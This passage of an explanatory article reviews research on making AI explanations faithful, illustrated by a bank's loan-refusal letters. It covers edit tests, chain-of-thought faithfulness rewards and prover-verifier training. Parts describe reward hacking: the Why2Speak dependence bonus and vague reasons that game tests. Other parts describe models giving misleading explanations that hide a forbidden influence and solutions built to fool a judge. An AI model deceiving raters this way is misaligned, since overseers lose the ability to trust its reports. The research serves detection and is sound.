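*X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system that combined training on a task with a later test of understanding. People saw a blurred photograph and had to answer a question about it, such as whether the person in it was walking or running. They could ask the system questions, and it answered by sharpening small circles of the image. It used reinforcement learning to learn where to put the circles and how large and sharp to make them. Afterwards, people looked at new, unblurred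 photographs and predicted what the system would detect. The researchers defined justified trust as correctly predicting when the system would succeed and when it would fail. By this measure, the system did better than standard methods such as saliency maps.

Response time is easier to record than understanding. Lage and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used people's average response time as a signal of how interpretable a model was. People answered questions using a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions leading to a prediction, and the researchers preferred trees that people could use quickly. They needed only seven to nine people per model.

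Response times are noisy, though. One person who took the same quiz ten times became about two seconds faster. When the researchers tested online workers, the average times for two trees of different complexity were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, each with a standard error of over two seconds, so the simpler tree was not measurably faster to use. Speed is also easy to game if nobody checks the answers. Someone who has read the income explanation has to look at only one number in each new application, so they could answer very quickly but would usually be wrong.

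### Changing the factor an explanation names

The bank can also test the claim in the letter without readers. If a letter gives the woman's income as the reason for the decision, the bank raises the income on her application and scores it again.

The change in income raises her total from 46 to 49, and the system still refuses her. A longer stay at her address would add 22 points, but that alone wouldn't get her approved either. A test that only checked whether the decision changed would therefore reject both letters, so the bank has to compare the changes in score to tell them apart. If it could see only decisions, it would have to change her address and debts together, or start from an applicant closer to the pass mark.

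In September 2026, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, turned such edits into training data. The systems they wanted to explain were reward models for language models' responses. Their method has four steps:

1. **Learn the format.** A small language model, the explainer, imitates explanations that GPT-4o wrote of why a reward model scored one response above another.
2. **Propose reasons.** The explainer suggests several features that might have earned the better response its higher score.
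3. **Edit both responses.** For each feature, the method adds it to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
4. **Train on the results.** If the first score rises and the second falls, the reason counts as preferred. The explainer then learns from pairs of preferred and rejected reasons by direct preference optimization.

Requiring both changes makes it less likely that a reason passes by luck. Here are the results for the smallest explainer with each of three reward models, before and after step 4:

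| Reward model | Reasons that passed both edits | Accuracy in predicting the reward model's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 32% → 48% | 74% → 92% |
| Skywork | 27% → 41% | 61% → 86% |
| RM-Mistral | 38% → 43% | 78% → 87% |

The gain in the first column is unsurprising, because the explainer had trained on the same kind of edit. The gain in the second is more persuasive, because predicting preferences is a different task. Even after training, more than half of the reasons failed the two-way test.

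During training, every proposed reason requires two rewrites and two new scores, but the finished explainer needs neither. The main way to game the test is to be vague. If the explainer said that a response was "more helpful," a rewrite to add helpfulness could improve the response in many ways, and the response's score would rise whatever the true reason was. He and colleagues guard against this by asking for single, specific features.

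Their method could also help a bank that trains on ratings, because it can reveal which features a reward model has learned to reward. The researchers collected features unrelated to quality, added them to the worse response in many pairs, and retrained the reward model to still score the better response higher. The retrained model did better on tests of its resistance to such features. Before training a model to write its letters, a bank could use the same method to check whether its reward model gives higher scores for length or sympathy.

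### Rewards for faithful reasoning

When a language model writes out its reasoning, researchers can edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on one such measure improves others. The study is also a chapter of Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

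They used six measures. Three cut the reasoning short, replace it with filler such as dots, or insert a mistake. If the model was relying on the reasoning, its confidence in its answer should then fall. A fourth rewords the reasoning, which should make no difference. A fifth makes the model unlearn the knowledge in one step of the reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. The last compares the parts of the question that influenced the reasoning with the parts that influenced the answer.

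For each question, the researchers sampled several pieces of reasoning and trained the model to favor the one rated most faithful by one measure over the one rated least faithful. They then tested the model on the other measures. Training on one of the four measures that edit the reasoning improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, and training on the unlearning score improved the other measures in 47 of 55. But among the four editing measures, training on one improved another only two thirds of the time, and training on inserted mistakes made the rewording score worse in 8 of 12 cases.

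These results suggest that the measures have something in common, which is encouraging because nobody has a direct measure of faithfulness to check them against. The improvements were small, though. The best editing measure raised the unlearning score, which runs from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.04. Most of the measures are also too slow to compute during reinforcement learning, so Sun and colleagues prepared their pairs in advance.

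Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, put a measure of this kind directly into the reward, and it did not help. Their model followed a group conversation and decided at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The reward was

> reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. "Dependence" is 1 if cutting the model's reasoning off partway would change the decision, and 0 otherwise. A right decision therefore earned 1.3 if it depended on the reasoning and 1 if it didn't. After training, the model relied on the content of its reasoning about as much as both the original model and one trained only to be correct.

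The flaw is in how the reward measures dependence. When this model can't reason first, it speaks up almost every time, including at 99% of the moments when it should stay silent. Cutting its reasoning short pushes it toward speaking, so its decision can change regardless of what the reasoning said. Replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions. A model could therefore earn the bonus by depending on the presence of reasoning text, regardless of its content.

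The experiment reveals this loophole but doesn't show that the model exploited it, because the behavior the bonus targeted didn't increase either. Training for correctness alone also failed to improve the decisions. The algorithm learns by comparing eight attempts at the same decision, so it learned nothing when all eight gave the same answer, even if that answer was wrong. The training method may therefore be partly responsible for the failure.

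A better reward could depend only on how much more real reasoning affects decisions than filler does. Mendi and Bent found that keeping the first half of the reasoning brought decisions closer to the original ones than filler did, so the content had a modest effect of its own.

This also matters for the more encouraging study. Two of its measures cut reasoning short or replace it with filler, and the filler measure carried over best to unlearning. The measures might agree partly because models merely need some text before they answer. The unlearning score is harder to dismiss this way, because unlearning changes what the model knows rather than what it has written.

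### Better-informed ratings

A developer can keep the ratings but give the raters more information. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) did this for reward models, which normally receive only the text of a response.

The researchers first measured how much using a reward model made explanations less accurate. They told a language model to choose "his" or "her" in a sentence that mentioned an occupation, to avoid relying on stereotypes, and to explain its choice. When they used a reward model to pick the best of 16 responses instead of taking a single one, stereotypical choices rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, but explanations that acknowledged the occupation's influence rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. In a similar test with math problems, the reward model gave correct responses lower scores when they disclosed the use of a forbidden answer key than when they didn't mention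 it.

The researchers addressed this with an edit test. They replaced the occupation with a neutral word such as "person," checked whether the choice changed, and gave the reward model the result along with the response. This made misleading explanations less common in these controlled settings. The bank could also attach a note to each letter it sends to raters, such as "Raising this applicant's income to the maximum would add 3 points." The method works only for factors that someone has thought to test. It also mainly removes the advantage of hiding a forbidden influence, since a reward model may still give a response a lower score for disclosing one.

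Raters can also be better informed if they see the consequences of advice before rating it. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argued that people who rate advice immediately are rating their own forecast of how it will turn out, and that the adviser can inflate this forecast. They showed raters simulated outcomes first, so that training did not have to wait for real ones. The woman would probably rate the income explanation much lower after reapplying with a higher salary and being refused again.

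Such hindsight ratings are slow to collect unless the bank simulates the outcome, and most applicants never reapply. The ratings can also be misleading. If she waited three years, earned more, paid off her debts and then got the loan, she might conclude that the income explanation had been right.

Another approach is to train models to write explanations that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to judge solutions to school math problems. They rewarded a larger model sometimes for correct solutions that the small model accepted, and sometimes for wrong solutions that fooled it. Over several rounds, the small model became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure more accurately judged the solutions meant to be correct.

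This requires known right answers during training, which the points table would supply. The text must also contain something that a limited reader can check. A math solution shows its steps, but the income explanation has no step that would reveal the error, so a judge who saw only the letter could not learn to reject it reliably. The judge would need a way to try out changes to the application.

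### Combining tests with clarity ratings

A letter that passes every test of accuracy can still be unreadable, so the bank has reason to keep collecting clarity ratings. It could combine the ratings and the accuracy tests into a single reward. In the earlier example, raters' preferences gave the income explanation a reward 0.5 higher than the address explanation, and training at a β of 0.25 raised its share from 30% to 76%. The bank could add a bonus for letters that pass an edit test, which only the address explanation passes. With a bonus of 0.3, the income explanation still has the higher reward, and its share rises to 49%. With a bonus of 1, its share falls to about 5%. The outcome depends on the size of the bonus, which the bank has to choose, and for any fixed bonus, a false letter that appeals enough to raters can still earn a higher total reward than an accurate one.

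The alternative is to discard letters that fail the test and rank the rest by clarity. If the test were perfect, any letter that gave a false reason would be discarded, however appealing it was. If no letter passed, the bank could send a plain list of where the applicant fell short.

Real tests sometimes pass explanations they should reject, and ranking by appeal favors the ones raters like. Suppose the test wrongly passes one in ten income explanations, at random, and raters always prefer those to address explanations. If the bank picks from five letters, the chance that at least one is an income explanation that passed the test is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%, compared with 83% without a test. But if it picks from 50 letters, the chance is 78%. The bank would do better to generate few candidates, or to apply a second, different test to the winner.

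It is uncertain how much satisfaction the bank would give up, but a March 2026 study of product recommendations seems to suggest that it need not give up any. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (Wang and Liu, 2026) describes a system that first selects facts that are true of the product and fit the customer's tastes, then has a language model write an explanation from them. Judges compared its explanations with those of two other systems for 450 customer-product pairs. They found Wang and Liu's more helpful and convincing in 52% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the product type and comparison system.

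"Faithful" in that study means true to the product and to the customer's tastes, not to how the recommender chose the product. One rival system was nearly as accurate. For books, 11% of the features it mentioned were false, compared with 10% for Wang and Liu's system. The two systems differed more in how many of the features they mentioned didn't match the customer's tastes, with 46% for the rival and 17% for Wang and Liu's. Judges probably preferred Wang and Liu's explanations to the rival's because they were more personal, which is a kind of appeal. The study is evidence that a developer can make explanations both more accurate and more appealing when the developer can choose which facts to mention.

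The bank has less choice, because it can't replace the woman's address with a reason she would find more natural, but it can still choose the wording. A letter saying that she would need both a longer stay and lower debts to pass is as faithful as the original address explanation, and it would correct the two wrong guesses in the table of ten applicants. To measure the loss in satisfaction, the bank could train one generator on clarity ratings alone and another on clarity ratings of letters that pass the edit test, then compare applicants' reactions. None of these studies made that comparison for explanations of a system's own decisions.
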